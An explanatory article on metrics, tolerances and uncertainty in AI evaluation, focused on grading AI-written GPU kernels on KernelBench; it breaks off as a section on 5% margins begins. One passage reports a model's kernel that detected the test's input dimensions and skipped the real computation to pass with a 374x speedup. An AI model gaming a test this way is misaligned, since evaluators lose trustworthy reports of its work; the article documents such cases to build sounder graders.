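# Choosing error metrics and tolerances for AI evaluation results

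## What error, tolerance and uncertainty mean when an AI system is measured

An AI evaluation is a test that turns the behaviour of an artificial intelligence system into a number or a verdict. Developers use evaluations to compare models, and governments have begun to rely on them to judge whether a model is dangerous. Many evaluations use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for grading the responses. The score is the resulting figure, very often the percentage of responses that the grader marks correct.

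To produce that figure, someone has to decide how to express the gap between a response and the right answer, how wide a gap to accept, and how much doubt to attach to the final score. Physicists and engineers faced the same choices long before anyone tested an AI model, and metrology, the science of measurement, has terms for them.

A score matters mainly as an estimate of something else. Suppose a model answers 320 of 400 mathematics questions correctly and so scores 80%. A reader usually wants to know what share of all such questions the model would get right or, more ambitiously, how well it reasons about mathematics. These are two different *measurands*, the metrologists' term for the quantities that someone sets out to measure. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, separates the raw benchmark score, which resembles an instrument reading, from the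 capability that a researcher infers from it through a statistical model. Researchers often skip this inference. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Steed and Bergman give the example of claims about mathematical reasoning that rest on accuracy at answering mathematics problems.

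How fully an evaluator must define the measurand depends on the accuracy they need. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes the standard reference, *Evaluation of measurement data: Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2008), known as the GUM. The GUM uses the example of a steel bar about a metre long. Anyone who wants its length to the nearest micrometre has to specify the temperature and pressure, because the bar expands and contracts. For the nearest millimetre, neither matters. Similarly, an evaluator can leave the wording of a benchmark prompt open if they only want to know whether a model gets half the questions right or nearly all of them, but they probably have to fix the wording to tell 80% from 81%.

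### Absolute, relative and mixed error

When a correct value is available, there are two basic ways to express how far a result falls from it:

absolute error = |result − reference|

relative error = |result − reference| / |reference|

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, not its direction. Absolute error is in the same unit as the quantity, such as metres or dollars. Relative error has no unit, and people usually give it as a percentage. A result of 1,001 against a reference of 1,000 has an absolute error of 1 and a relative error of 0.1%.

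A tolerance is the largest error that a test accepts as correct, and it can be set on either absolute or relative error. Relative error is misleading when the reference is near zero, because dividing by a tiny number inflates trivial differences. A result of 0.000003 against a reference of 0.000001 is 200% off, though the gap may be only rounding. If the reference is exactly zero, relative error is undefined. Absolute error works poorly when the references differ widely in size. With a fixed tolerance of 0.01, a test rejects 1,000.02 when the reference is 1,000, an error of only 0.002%, but accepts 0.009 when the reference is 0.001, even though the result is nine times the reference.

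Programmers therefore often combine the two, and accept a result when

|result − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. With both set to 0.01, the test works out as follows.

| Reference | Largest accepted error | As a share of the reference | Accepted results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01001 | 1,001% | −0.00901 to 0.01101 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 2% | 0.98 to 1.02 |
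| 1,000 | 10.01 | about 1% | 989.99 to 1,010.01 |

The absolute and relative terms are equal where the reference equals atol divided by rtol, which here is 1. Well above that point, the test is nearly a 1% relative test. Well below it, the absolute term makes up nearly all of the tolerance, so at a reference of 0.001, zero passes and so can a number with the wrong sign. Lowering atol to 0.00001 reduces the largest accepted error at 0.001 to 0.00002, or 2%, and changes almost nothing at 1,000. So atol needs to suit the smallest values that matter in the application, and a setting that works for one set of outputs can be too loose to catch errors in another. The right rtol depends partly on the calculation, because some calculations greatly magnify small input errors, by a factor called the condition number.

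Instrument makers state accuracy in the same mixed form. JCGM quotes a digital voltmeter's specification as 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of the range. For a reading of 0.928571 volts on the 1-volt range, that gives 13 microvolts plus 2, or 15. For a reading of 0.01 volts on the same range, the allowance would shrink to about 2.1 microvolts but would be about thirteen times larger as a share of the reading.

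### Error, uncertainty and tolerance

Piano (2026), in *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty*, gives the example of a part whose measured length is 50.00 ± 0.02 mm. Suppose the design drawing allows anything from 49.95 to 50.05 mm. The error is the difference between 50.00 mm and the part's true length, and it is unknown because the true length is unknown. The uncertainty is the 0.02 mm, which gives the range of values one could reasonably attribute to the length, given what one knows. The tolerance is the 0.05 mm. A designer chose it based on what the part has to do, and measurement could not have revealed it. JCGM explicitly excludes setting tolerance limits from the scope of its guide.

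A result can have almost no error and still have a large uncertainty, because the person who made the measurement can't know how close it is to the true value. Uncertainty is also separate from tolerance, and the two are considered together only when someone has to decide whether a result is acceptable. A second part that measures 50.04 ± 0.02 mm appears acceptable but may well be too long, so a cautious inspector would leave a guard band, a safety margin inside the limit.

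The error itself can be known only when the uncertainty of the reference is negligible for the purpose. JCGM allows that an inspector who tests a shop's scale with well-calibrated weights determines the scale's error, because the weights meet this condition. The same applies to grading a single numerical answer against a trustworthy key. The key's value is taken as true, and only the tolerance remains to be decided. No key lists a model's true ability, so an evaluator can only estimate it from a benchmark score and has to report an uncertainty.

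Metrologists traditionally split error into a random part and a systematic part. Random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next, and averaging reduces it. Systematic error pushes every measurement in the same direction, so averaging does not reduce it. If the answer key to a 400-question benchmark is wrong on 12 questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 97% on every run, and repeating the test will not reveal the mistake.

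### Type A and Type B evaluation

JCGM divides methods of quantifying uncertainty into two types. A Type A evaluation analyses repeated observations statistically. The evaluator takes n readings and computes their mean and their standard deviation s, which describes how widely single readings scatter around the mean. The uncertainty of the mean is s / √n. In the guide's example, twenty temperature readings have a mean of 100.14 °C and a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the uncertainty of the mean is 1.49 / √20, or 0.33 °C.

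A Type B evaluation draws on any other knowledge, such as a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate, earlier data or expert judgement. Often this shows only that a value lies within a distance *a* of the best estimate. JCGM then treats every value in that interval as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of a / √3. For the voltmeter, the bound of 15 microvolts gives a standard uncertainty of 8.7 microvolts. Repeated readings had given a Type A uncertainty of 12 microvolts. Independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the combined uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²), or about 15 microvolts.

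The labels Type A and Type B describe how someone estimated an uncertainty, not whether the error is random or systematic. A Type B estimate based on informed judgement can easily be as good as a Type A estimate from a short run of data, because a standard deviation computed from ten observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, and one from fifty by about 10%.

For a benchmark, the commonest Type A figure is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates that comes from sampling alone. If each response counts as 1 or 0 and the share correct is p, the standard error is close to

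√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the model with 320 correct answers out of 400, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or two percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 76.1% to 83.9%. If the evaluation were repeated many times, each with a fresh draw of questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

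The standard error formula assumes that the questions are independent draws from a larger pool, but ten questions about the same passage of text are unlikely to be independent. The formula is also unreliable when the observed failure rate is near 0% or 100%. A model with no failures in 400 trials gets a standard error of zero, yet a model that fails 0.75% of the time would have no failures in 400 independent trials about one time in twenty.

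The interval also does not cover doubts that sampling cannot reveal. Suppose that reviewers of the mathematics benchmark judge that mistakes in its answer key could move the score by up to two points either way. This adds a Type B uncertainty of 2 / √3, or about 1.2 points, and raises the combined uncertainty from 2.0 to 2.3 points. A full list of such contributions is called an uncertainty budget. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes confidence intervals, which concern the uncertainty of an estimate, from the standard deviation over repeated runs, which describes how much the score varies between runs. An evaluator who puts the same 400 questions to a model five times learns how variable its responses are, but very little about how it would have done on 400 other questions. Both figures tend to appear after a ± sign, so readers cannot tell what the figure covers unless the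 evaluator says which one it is.

### Four ways to compare two failure rates

Much of the reporting on AI compares two percentages, which can be done in several ways. In a hypothetical example, model A fails on 40% of tasks and model B on 20%.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 40 − 20 | 20 points | How many more tasks in every hundred go wrong with A |
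| Risk ratio | 40 / 20 | 2 | How many times as often A fails |
| Ratio of success rates | 80 / 60 | 1.33 | How much more finished work B delivers from the same number of tasks |
| Odds ratio | (40/60) / (20/80) | 2.67 | By what factor failures weigh more heavily against successes with A |

All four figures are correct. A company that pays a person to repair each failure should look at the difference in percentage points, because its costs depend on the number of failures. The risk ratio suits someone who wants to know what proportion of failures changing models would remove, which here is half. But a seller of model A could just as truthfully say that its rival completes only a third more tasks.

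The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Model A's odds of failure are 40 to 60 and model B's are 20 to 80, so the odds ratio of A to B is 2.67. Counting successes instead of failures inverts the odds ratio to 1/2.67, so the size of the gap stays the same. The risk ratio of A to B, by contrast, is 2 for failures and 0.75 for successes, and neither figure can be worked out from the other alone. People misread the odds ratio as a ratio of failure rates, but model A fails twice as often as model B, not 2.67 times as often.

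Failure rates of 4% and 2% also give a risk ratio of 2, but the difference is now only two percentage points, the ratio of success rates has fallen to 1.02, and the odds ratio is 2.04, almost the same as the risk ratio. At low failure rates, "twice as likely to fail" can therefore describe a change that most users would never notice, or one that matters a great deal if a single failure is a catastrophe.

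### Scales on which percentages mean something

Ratios and percentages make sense only when a scale has a true zero. The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted scales by the comparisons they support. Perrier uses his scheme, as does *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025). On a ratio scale, such as length or the energy that a training run consumes, zero means none of the thing, so "twice as much" makes sense. On an interval scale, such as calendar years, differences have meaning but the zero is arbitrary, so the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000. Perrier treats the capability scores that statisticians derive from patterns of right and wrong answers as interval scales. If two models have such scores of 100 and 150, the second looks 50% better. Adding 1,000 to every score changes nothing of substance, but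 the second model then looks only 4.5% better, even though the gap is still 50. Leaderboard ranks give only an order, and a bare category such as "correct" has no order at all. The percentage of correct answers has a true zero as a share of questions, but a model that scores 0% on a hard mathematics test may still know some mathematics, so a doubled score doesn't prove doubled ability.

### What metrology offers AI, and what it lacks

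Perrier argues that AI evaluation "has little in the way of metrology" and that nobody can properly compare its results. The paper sets out a programme for a new theory rather than surveying how evaluators work. Keller and colleagues make narrower claims that are easier to check. They say that many evaluators do not state precisely what they have measured, and that some benchmark results are presented without error bars.

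Institutions have started to respond. The former International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and it completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the national metrology institute, has a new Centre for AI Measurement. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, reports that the centre's call for evidence in September was meant to help decide which testing problems it takes up first. Duncan, who works at NPL, argues in *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI* that such institutes already know how to propagate uncertainty, check data quality and trace a measurement through a chain of comparisons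 to a primary standard. The first two skills carry over to AI fairly directly, but traceability looks much harder because there is no primary standard for reasoning.

Metrology's guidance on uncertainty does not fully cover AI evaluation. JCGM wrote its guide chiefly for well-defined physical quantities with an essentially unique value, whereas "correct" is what metrologists call a nominal property, a category without magnitude, like a blood group. The third edition of the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* states that measurement does not apply to nominal properties. They are "examined" instead, and the resulting uncertainty is not measurement uncertainty. The guides do cover verdicts that come from comparing a measured quantity with a limit, such as whether a water sample contains too much mercury. Checking a numerical answer against a tolerance resembles that case, but grading an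 essay or a legal argument does not.

Metrologists disagree about how to treat categories. One comment on the draft fourth edition proposed widening the definition of "quantity" to include them and dropping the separate chapter on them. JCGM refused, saying this would contradict a century of tradition. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), the draft that went to a vote from April to July 2026, keeps the old definition of measurement and adds a chapter on nominal properties, with an entry for "examination uncertainty". Metrologists also disagree about how to define measurement uncertainty. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records a proposal to redefine it, without mathematics, as the doubt about a value that remains after measurement. Two thirds of about 450 respondents at a webinar liked the proposal, but half wanted more justification. The committee's two working groups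 could not agree, so the draft for voting kept the existing definition. The minutes also mention a workshop on AI in November 2025, where participants saw a need for terms that metrologists and AI researchers could share.

The most developed proposal for expressing uncertainty about categories comes from Bilson and three colleagues, all affiliated with NPL. They propose that a classifier give a probability for each possible category instead of returning only one. These probabilities express uncertainty about a category as a range of values does for a length, and they can be condensed into a single index from 0 (certain) to 1 (all categories equally likely). Bilson and colleagues apply the idea to satellite maps of land cover and to the detection of an irregular heartbeat. It extends naturally to grading AI answers, but the evaluator must again choose a metric. If a grader gives "correct"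 a probability of 0.9 and "incorrect" 0.1, the normalised information entropy, one of their candidate indices, is 0.47, while another, Wilcox's variation ratio, is 0.20.

For benchmark scores, the gap in the guides is narrower than it first appears. A single verdict is a category, but the share of correct verdicts is a number, so the ordinary tools for standard errors apply to it. These tools don't account for uncertainty about whether each verdict is correct. Suppose a grader is sure that 300 of 400 answers are right and 60 are wrong, and gives even odds on the other 40. The best estimate of the score is 80%. If the doubts about the 40 answers are unrelated, they largely cancel and add an uncertainty of only 0.8 percentage points. But if one ambiguity in the grading instructions causes all 40 doubts, the answers are either all right or all wrong, and the score is either 85% or 75%.

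## Checking AI-written GPU code against a fixed tolerance

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. One kernel might multiply two matrices, while another combines several steps so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory. A faster kernel produces the same output in less time, but writing one takes detailed knowledge of the hardware. Researchers now test how well language models can do it.

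Researchers usually test AI-written GPU code on KernelBench, a benchmark that Anne Ouyang and colleagues published in 2025. Most studies use 250 of its tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole neural networks. Each task supplies a reference program written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and the AI must write a faster program that behaves identically. The grader runs both programs on a few random inputs of one fixed size and compares the outputs number by number. If every pair is close enough, the new program counts as correct, and the grader compares its running time with the reference's.

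METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, from February 2025, was an early study that built on the benchmark. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, treats kernel writing as evidence on whether AI could automate AI research. Such automation might make AI development too fast for society to adapt to, and many companies address it in their safety policies. Kernels are a concrete bottleneck, and METR roughly estimates that optimised ones save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide. The study does not conclude that models could replace kernel engineers. Leading developers probably spend about five engineer-years on each model architecture, and the AI-written kernels were never as sophisticated as the best that experts had published. Any inference from the benchmark to AI research depends on the kernels being correct, which is judged using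 a tolerance.

### A program that returns only zeros

Softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. With 16,384 classes, the average probability is 1 / 16,384, or about 0.00006. A program that ignores its input and returns zero for every class has an absolute error of about 0.00006 per number. It easily passes an absolute tolerance of 0.001, even though its relative error is 100% on every number.

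Accounts of KernelBench's tolerance differ. METR gives it as an absolute 0.01. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, say the original check used the mixed formula with both terms at 0.01, and a later version used 0.0001 for single-precision numbers. None of these settings is tight enough for this softmax.

| Tolerance | Accepted error, as a multiple of an output of 0.00006 | Verdict on all zeros |
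|---|---|---|
| Absolute, 0.01 | about 164 | Pass |
| Absolute, 0.001 | about 16 | Pass |
| Absolute, 0.0001 | about 1.6 | Pass |
| Relative, 0.01 | 0.01 | Fail |

Adding a 1% relative tolerance to the absolute ones changes almost nothing, because 1% of 0.00006 is only 0.0000006. A useless program that outputs only zeros passes at a tolerance of 0.0001 when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in KernelBench's standard test, because the 16,384 correct probabilities then run from about 0.000036 to 0.000097. If the inputs instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, about eight of the probabilities would exceed 0.001, and the program would fail even at a tolerance of 0.001.

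METR dealt with such cases by removing tasks. It dropped those whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because rounding errors probably dominate at that size. It also dropped tasks whose outputs barely changed from one random input to the next, since a program could store the answer, and tasks whose outputs were too uniform. An example is the mean of a softmax, which is the same whatever the input. The filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks (18%), after METR had repaired some others by varying the model weights.

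The filter on small outputs makes sense because a program that returns only zeros always passes an absolute tolerance of 0.01 when every correct output is smaller than that. The stated reason, that small outputs are noisy, is less convincing. A computer stores 0.00006 with about the same relative precision as 60, so small outputs are not necessarily noisy. The tolerance was too wide for them, and a narrower one would have kept legitimate operations such as softmax in the benchmark. How narrow it can be depends on how much error a correct program makes.

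### How rounding error builds up

Computers store most numbers with a fixed count of binary digits and round whatever does not fit. The unit roundoff, written *u*, is the largest relative error that one rounding can cause. In single precision (fp32), which keeps 24 significant binary digits, *u* is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. AI models often use shorter formats to save memory and time. For fp16, *u* is 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, and for bf16 it is 2⁻⁸, about 0.004.

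Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Between 256 and 512, bf16 can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. A program that adds the two 1s first gets 2, and then 258. Both programs are correct, but their results differ by 0.8%. A GPU splits a long sum among many parallel workers, so a fast kernel will rarely add in the same order as the reference, and it would be unreasonable to require identical outputs.

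Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, sets out two limits on the error of a sum of *n* products. The classical one covers the worst case:

|computed − exact| ≤ *nu* / (1 − *nu*) × (sum of the sizes of the terms)

A term in a sum can be rounded as many as *n* times. If every rounding has the largest possible relative error, *u*, in the same direction, the errors add up to about *nu*.

In practice some roundings go up and others down. The mathematicians Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary treated them as independent random errors that average zero. Such errors partly cancel, and their total grows like the distance covered by someone who takes *n* steps at random forwards or backwards, which is proportional to √*n*. The limit becomes approximately

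|computed − exact| ≤ *λ*√*n* *u* × (sum of the sizes of the terms)

where *λ* sets the level of confidence. The chance of exceeding the limit is at most about 2*n* × exp(−*λ*²/2).

For a million terms in single precision, the worst-case limit on rounding error is 6.3% of the sum of the terms' absolute values. With *λ* = 7, the probabilistic limit is 0.042%, about 150 times tighter, and the chance of exceeding it is below 1 in 20,000. A grader that uses the worst-case limit as its tolerance will therefore accept many faulty programs.

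The tighter limit depends on the errors being independent, and Shi gives a case where they are not. A program rounds a single number to bf16, with an error of 1/512, then multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds up the results. The same error enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total is off by exactly 8. Treating the 4,096 errors as independent gives a limit of 1.42, which would reject this correct program every time. Hardware can break the assumption too. On both GPUs that Shi tested, the units that multiply matrices showed a bias towards zero, consistent with cutting off surplus digits instead of rounding.

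### Cancellation

Both limits are proportional to the sum of the terms' absolute values, not to the result. When large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the result can be tiny while the error stays the same, so the relative error of a correct program has no upper bound.

In single precision, 10,000,000.4 − 10,000,000 gives 0 instead of 0.4, because the format holds only whole numbers near ten million and the computer stores the first number as 10,000,000. That rounding changes the first number by only four parts in a hundred million. The condition number of a sum is the total size of the terms divided by the size of the result, which here is 20,000,000.4 / 0.4, or about 50 million. A relative tolerance wide enough to accept this result would also accept zero in place of almost any correct answer.

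A program can also create cancellation that the task does not require. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a kernel written by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that had to compute a variance. The kernel subtracted the square of the mean from the mean of the squares, which needs only one pass through the data but may subtract two nearly equal numbers. On KernelBench's usual inputs, its error was below 0.0001. The largest error rose to 0.236 when the researchers multiplied the inputs by 3, and to 0.089 when they multiplied them by 0.01. Computing the mean first and then averaging the squared distances from it avoids the problem. A grader should fail this kernel but pass one whose error comes from the task itself, and it needs some knowledge of the calculation to do so.

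### Choosing between 0.001 and 0.0001

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave seven models five attempts at each task and graded single-precision kernels at a tolerance of 0.001. They argue that 0.0001 is too strict for programs that add numbers in a different order. For a sum of *n* = 1,000,000 terms, they estimate the rounding error by multiplying the unit roundoff by √*n*, which gives 0.00012, just over the stricter limit.

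That estimate is twice as large as it should be, because the paper gives 2⁻²⁴ as 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, which is the value of 2⁻²³. With the correct value, 5.96 × 10⁻⁸, the estimate is 0.00006, which is within the stricter limit. The paper also puts the total error from several sums in a row at up to 0.0006. Halving that leaves 0.0003, so the argument still holds for long chains of operations but not for a single sum. These are also relative errors, so the absolute tolerance they imply depends on the size of the output. In the softmax example, a relative error of 0.0001 is an absolute error of only 0.000000006.

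The choice greatly affected the results for single operations. Speedup here is the reference program's running time divided by the kernel's, so a value below 1 means the kernel is slower. The averages cover only the tasks a model solved.

| Model | Correct at 0.001 | Correct at 0.0001 | Speedup at 0.001 | Speedup at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 83% | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 83% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
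| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% | 71% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96% | 72% | 0.32 | 0.64 |

GPT-5.5's kernels are on average slower than PyTorch at a tolerance of 0.001 but appear 25% faster at 0.0001. No kernel improved, but the stricter tolerance removed 16 tasks from the average. The two averages imply that GPT-5.5's kernels for those tasks ran at about 0.16 times PyTorch's speed or less. Zhang and colleagues explain that many of these tasks involve long sums, which are both less accurate and harder to speed up. The tolerance also affects comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.7's speedup is about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's at 0.001 but matches it at 0.0001. Anyone who reports speed only for correct programs should therefore also report the share of programs that are correct and check whether the ranking changes with the tolerance.

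### Tolerances derived from the calculation

A grader can avoid a single limit for all tasks by working out each limit from the calculation. Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026), in *HPCAgent-Bench*, do this for a collection of 722 kernels that includes scientific codes as well as machine learning. In single precision they start from a relative tolerance of 0.001 and an absolute one of 0.00001. They raise the absolute tolerance where necessary to

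*ε* × √(number of terms in the sum) × (largest number in the reference output)

where *ε*, the machine epsilon, is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the format can represent. It is twice the unit roundoff, and in single precision it equals 2⁻²³, the value that Zhang and colleagues printed by mistake.

A further check covers the output as a whole. The square root of the sum of the squared errors must be at most 0.001 times the square root of the sum of the squared reference values. An all-zero output always fails this check, however small the correct values are, because its errors are as large as those values. For example, in a softmax over a million classes, each probability would be around 0.000001, so an all-zero output would pass the number-by-number comparison but fail this check.

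Budanaz and colleagues' grader marks a case as ungradeable, not wrong, if rounding alone could exceed the relative tolerance, which happens at about 70 million terms in single precision. On some inputs of older benchmarks, cancellation had made it impossible to tell correct programs from faulty ones, so the researchers changed the inputs. They then corrupted correct double-precision outputs in 17 ways. The number-by-number comparison accepted at most 2.1% of the corrupted outputs for simple loops and 7.0% for scientific codes, and the whole-output check reduced the figure for scientific codes to at most 3.2%. The error in correct programs was at most 3.8% of the whole-output limit, so that limit could probably be tighter still.

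Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate limit for every number in the output. A tester writes a version of the reference program that states where the kernel rounds and to which format. The tool runs this version on an input in double precision, tracks how far each rounding could move each result, and derives the range of outputs a correct kernel could produce on that input.

Shi tested numoracle on 13 operations from three open-source libraries and on two generations of GPU. To measure detection, Shi planted small faults in working kernels, such as cutting off digits instead of rounding, or shifting the boundary of an array by one. On the newer GPU, numoracle caught 116 of 124 faults, while four rules that used preset tolerances or a standard formula caught 59 to 83. It raised no false alarm in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on either GPU. PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of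 the correct runs from one library and all of those from another.

Many of these false alarms occurred because the reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one case, the exact value was about 0.00146491 and the kernel returned 0.00146484. The PyTorch reference, computed in bf16, returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, so the grader marked the kernel wrong. Computing the reference in higher precision would have avoided this.

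The tolerance a correct program needs also depends on the inputs. For one operation, correct programs needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs but 0.125, 20 times as much, on inputs whose values were nearly all zero. A fixed tolerance of 0.00625 would therefore reject correct programs on the nearly all-zero inputs, and raising it to 0.125 would miss faults on the random ones. Shi tried 400 ways of tuning fixed tolerances on one library. Among those with at most 1% false alarms on every group of inputs, the best caught 31 of 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50. A tolerance tuned using the planted faults caught 52, but it rejected 70% of correct runs on the nearly all-zero inputs.

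Tolerances based on past errors have the same weakness. Shah and Shrestha describe Sarkar's rule, which sets the tolerance at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the errors seen in correct runs. In Sarkar's own test, the rule raised detection from 73% to 82% and rejected about 1% of correct runs. When Shi applied it to other kernels, it rejected 31% to 41% of later correct runs, and at least 90% on the nearly-zero inputs.

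numoracle's guarantee is conditional. It assumes that rounding errors average zero, that the chip and its mathematical functions are as accurate as calibration suggests, that no value leaves the range of its format, and that the tool's own arithmetic is accurate enough. An alternative mode drops the assumption about averages, and on the library with 53 faults it still caught 50. When Shi reran 634 calls on unusual inputs for which the tool could not fully establish its limits, it returned "inconclusive" every time. Someone also has to write the annotated reference, usually in fewer than 30 lines, and on one library the check took a median of 83 times as long as the kernel. Planted faults may not resemble real ones, but Shi also reproduced nine past changes to the libraries, and the tool detected all eight accuracy faults among them.

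Developers seem to loosen tolerances more often than they tighten them. In the histories of 11 open-source libraries, Shi found 125 changes that appeared to loosen a tolerance and 70 that appeared to tighten one. A manual check of 40 changes from each group confirmed 35 as loosening and 25 as tightening, which gives a corrected ratio of about 2.5 to 1. One library had tested a kernel with both tolerance terms at 0.5 and checked only a small part of the output, so the test missed a bug that made the kernel read from the wrong place in memory. Another library still uses an absolute tolerance of 10,000. The study does not establish why developers loosen tolerances more often, but a plausible reason is that a false alarm stops their work at once, while a missed fault may go unnoticed for months.

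### Faults that no tolerance can catch

Some wrong kernels produce exactly the right output on the test inputs. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. KernelBench's inputs for it are all positive, so a program that returns its input unchanged gives the correct output. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that did this whenever the input had the dimensions used in the test, and computed ReLU otherwise. Its error was zero and its speedup was 374x. Zhang and colleagues caught it by reversing the sign of the inputs, one of three changes in their hidden tests. The other two multiply the inputs by 3 and by 0.01.

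A kernel by Kimi K2.6 passed even those checks. It had to multiply a table of about a billion random numbers by a list of labels, and it matched the labels to the rows instead of the columns. But the task's only output was an average over the whole table, which the mistake changed by less than 0.001. Two AI models spotted the fault by reading the code. Numerical tests could have exposed it by comparing the numbers before averaging, and Shi found that this revealed two planted faults in another operation.

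Shah and Shrestha's audit gives an idea of how common such problems are. They took 2,638 AI-written kernels that another project had apparently accepted as correct and ran them through a stricter verifier with ten further checks. These covered cases such as other input sizes, extreme values, repeated runs, and inputs containing infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid operation such as 0/0). KernelBench's original check passed 2,472 of the kernels, but the verifier rejected 1,487 of those. Only 14 kernels failed the original check and passed the verifier.

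Tightening the original tolerance a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, made little difference. Of the 1,487 kernels that had passed the standard check but failed the verifier, 1,263 still passed the check, so the stricter tolerance caught only 224 of them, or 15%. It rejected about 240 more kernels in total, so few of the additional rejections were kernels that the verifier had passed.

The number of disputed kernels that are truly broken is less certain. Across the whole collection, 1,043 kernels (39.5%) failed a check that involves no tolerance. Of these, 868 returned an ordinary number where the reference returned NaN or infinity. This is a serious fault in training, where engineers use NaNs to detect problems, but someone writing a kernel for ordinary inputs may never have meant it to handle such values. Without the check for NaN and infinity, the failure rate falls to 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha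 examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be broken outright, 8 to have real faults whose importance depends on the tolerance, and 7 to be out of scope.

A better tolerance is therefore worth having but is not enough, because it improves the comparison only on the inputs that a grader tries. Derived tolerances do this much better than fixed ones. For a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, the easiest improvements are probably a higher-precision reference, a relative check on the whole output, and a few extra inputs that vary in sign and scale. A full error analysis of each task makes more sense for a library that many people depend on.

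### Measuring the speedup

Benchmarks usually combine the speedups on different tasks with a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the *n* values. Suppose a kernel runs twice as fast as the reference on one task and half as fast on another. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, so the kernel appears faster. But the reference's speedups over the kernel are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so the reference appears faster too. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

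The geometric mean also reduces the effect of extreme values. If a model only matched the reference on 99 tasks and had a speedup of 374 on one, the ordinary average would be 4.73 and the geometric mean 1.06. Several extreme values together can still matter. Zhang and colleagues excluded three tasks in which the correct output is always zero. GPT-5.5's code relied on this and correctly returned zeros, with speedups of 71, 34 and 235. Including those tasks would raise its geometric mean on chains of operations from 0.85 to about 0.98.

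Benchmarks also differ in how they treat slow kernels. If every attempt at a task was slower than the reference, METR counted the reference instead, so no speedup could fall below 1. This floor suits a user who can always keep the original program, but it hides slowdowns. A model that doubles the speed on half the tasks and halves it on the rest gets a geometric mean speedup of 1.41 with the floor and 1 without it. Zhang and colleagues use no floor. Budanaz and colleagues record a speedup or slowdown only if a statistical test supports it and otherwise enter 1, which keeps timing noise from being counted as progress.

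The reference program's speed matters just as much. PyTorch can multiply matrices much faster in a mode called TF32, which is less precise and can be switched on with one line of code. With this mode on and the hidden tests added, GPT-5.5's overall speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88. Most of the drop on chains of operations came from the faster reference. These figures can't be compared with METR's, which come from older models, a different set of tasks and up to 300 attempts per task.

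METR reported that three models together reached a speedup of 1.81, "15 times higher" than the 1.05 in the original KernelBench results. The speedup itself is about 1.7 times as large, while the gain over a speedup of 1 (no improvement) is about 16 times as large, at 0.81 compared with 0.05.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of speedups | 1.81 / 1.05 | 1.72 |
| Ratio of gains above 1 | 0.81 / 0.05 | 16.2 |
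| Ratio of running time saved | 44.8% / 4.8% | 9.4 |
| Difference in running time saved | 44.8% − 4.8% | 40 percentage points |

The claim evidently compares the gains above 1. The printed figures give 16.2 rather than 15, but rounding can explain the difference, since an original speedup of 1.054 would give exactly 15. The gain in the denominator is so small that rounding alone could put the result between about 14.7 and 18, while the ratio of speedups would stay between 1.71 and 1.74. A small reference value makes the ratio both large and unstable, as it does for relative error near zero. METR attributes the improvement mainly to better prompts and to software that let the models make repeated attempts. For a job that takes 100 hours with the reference code, the improvement would reduce the running time from about 95 hours to 55.

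## Grading numerical answers with a five percent margin

Many evaluations ask a language model for a single number, such as the height of a bar in a chart or the dose of a medical treatment. The grader needs a tolerance, and a common choice is 5% of the reference value.

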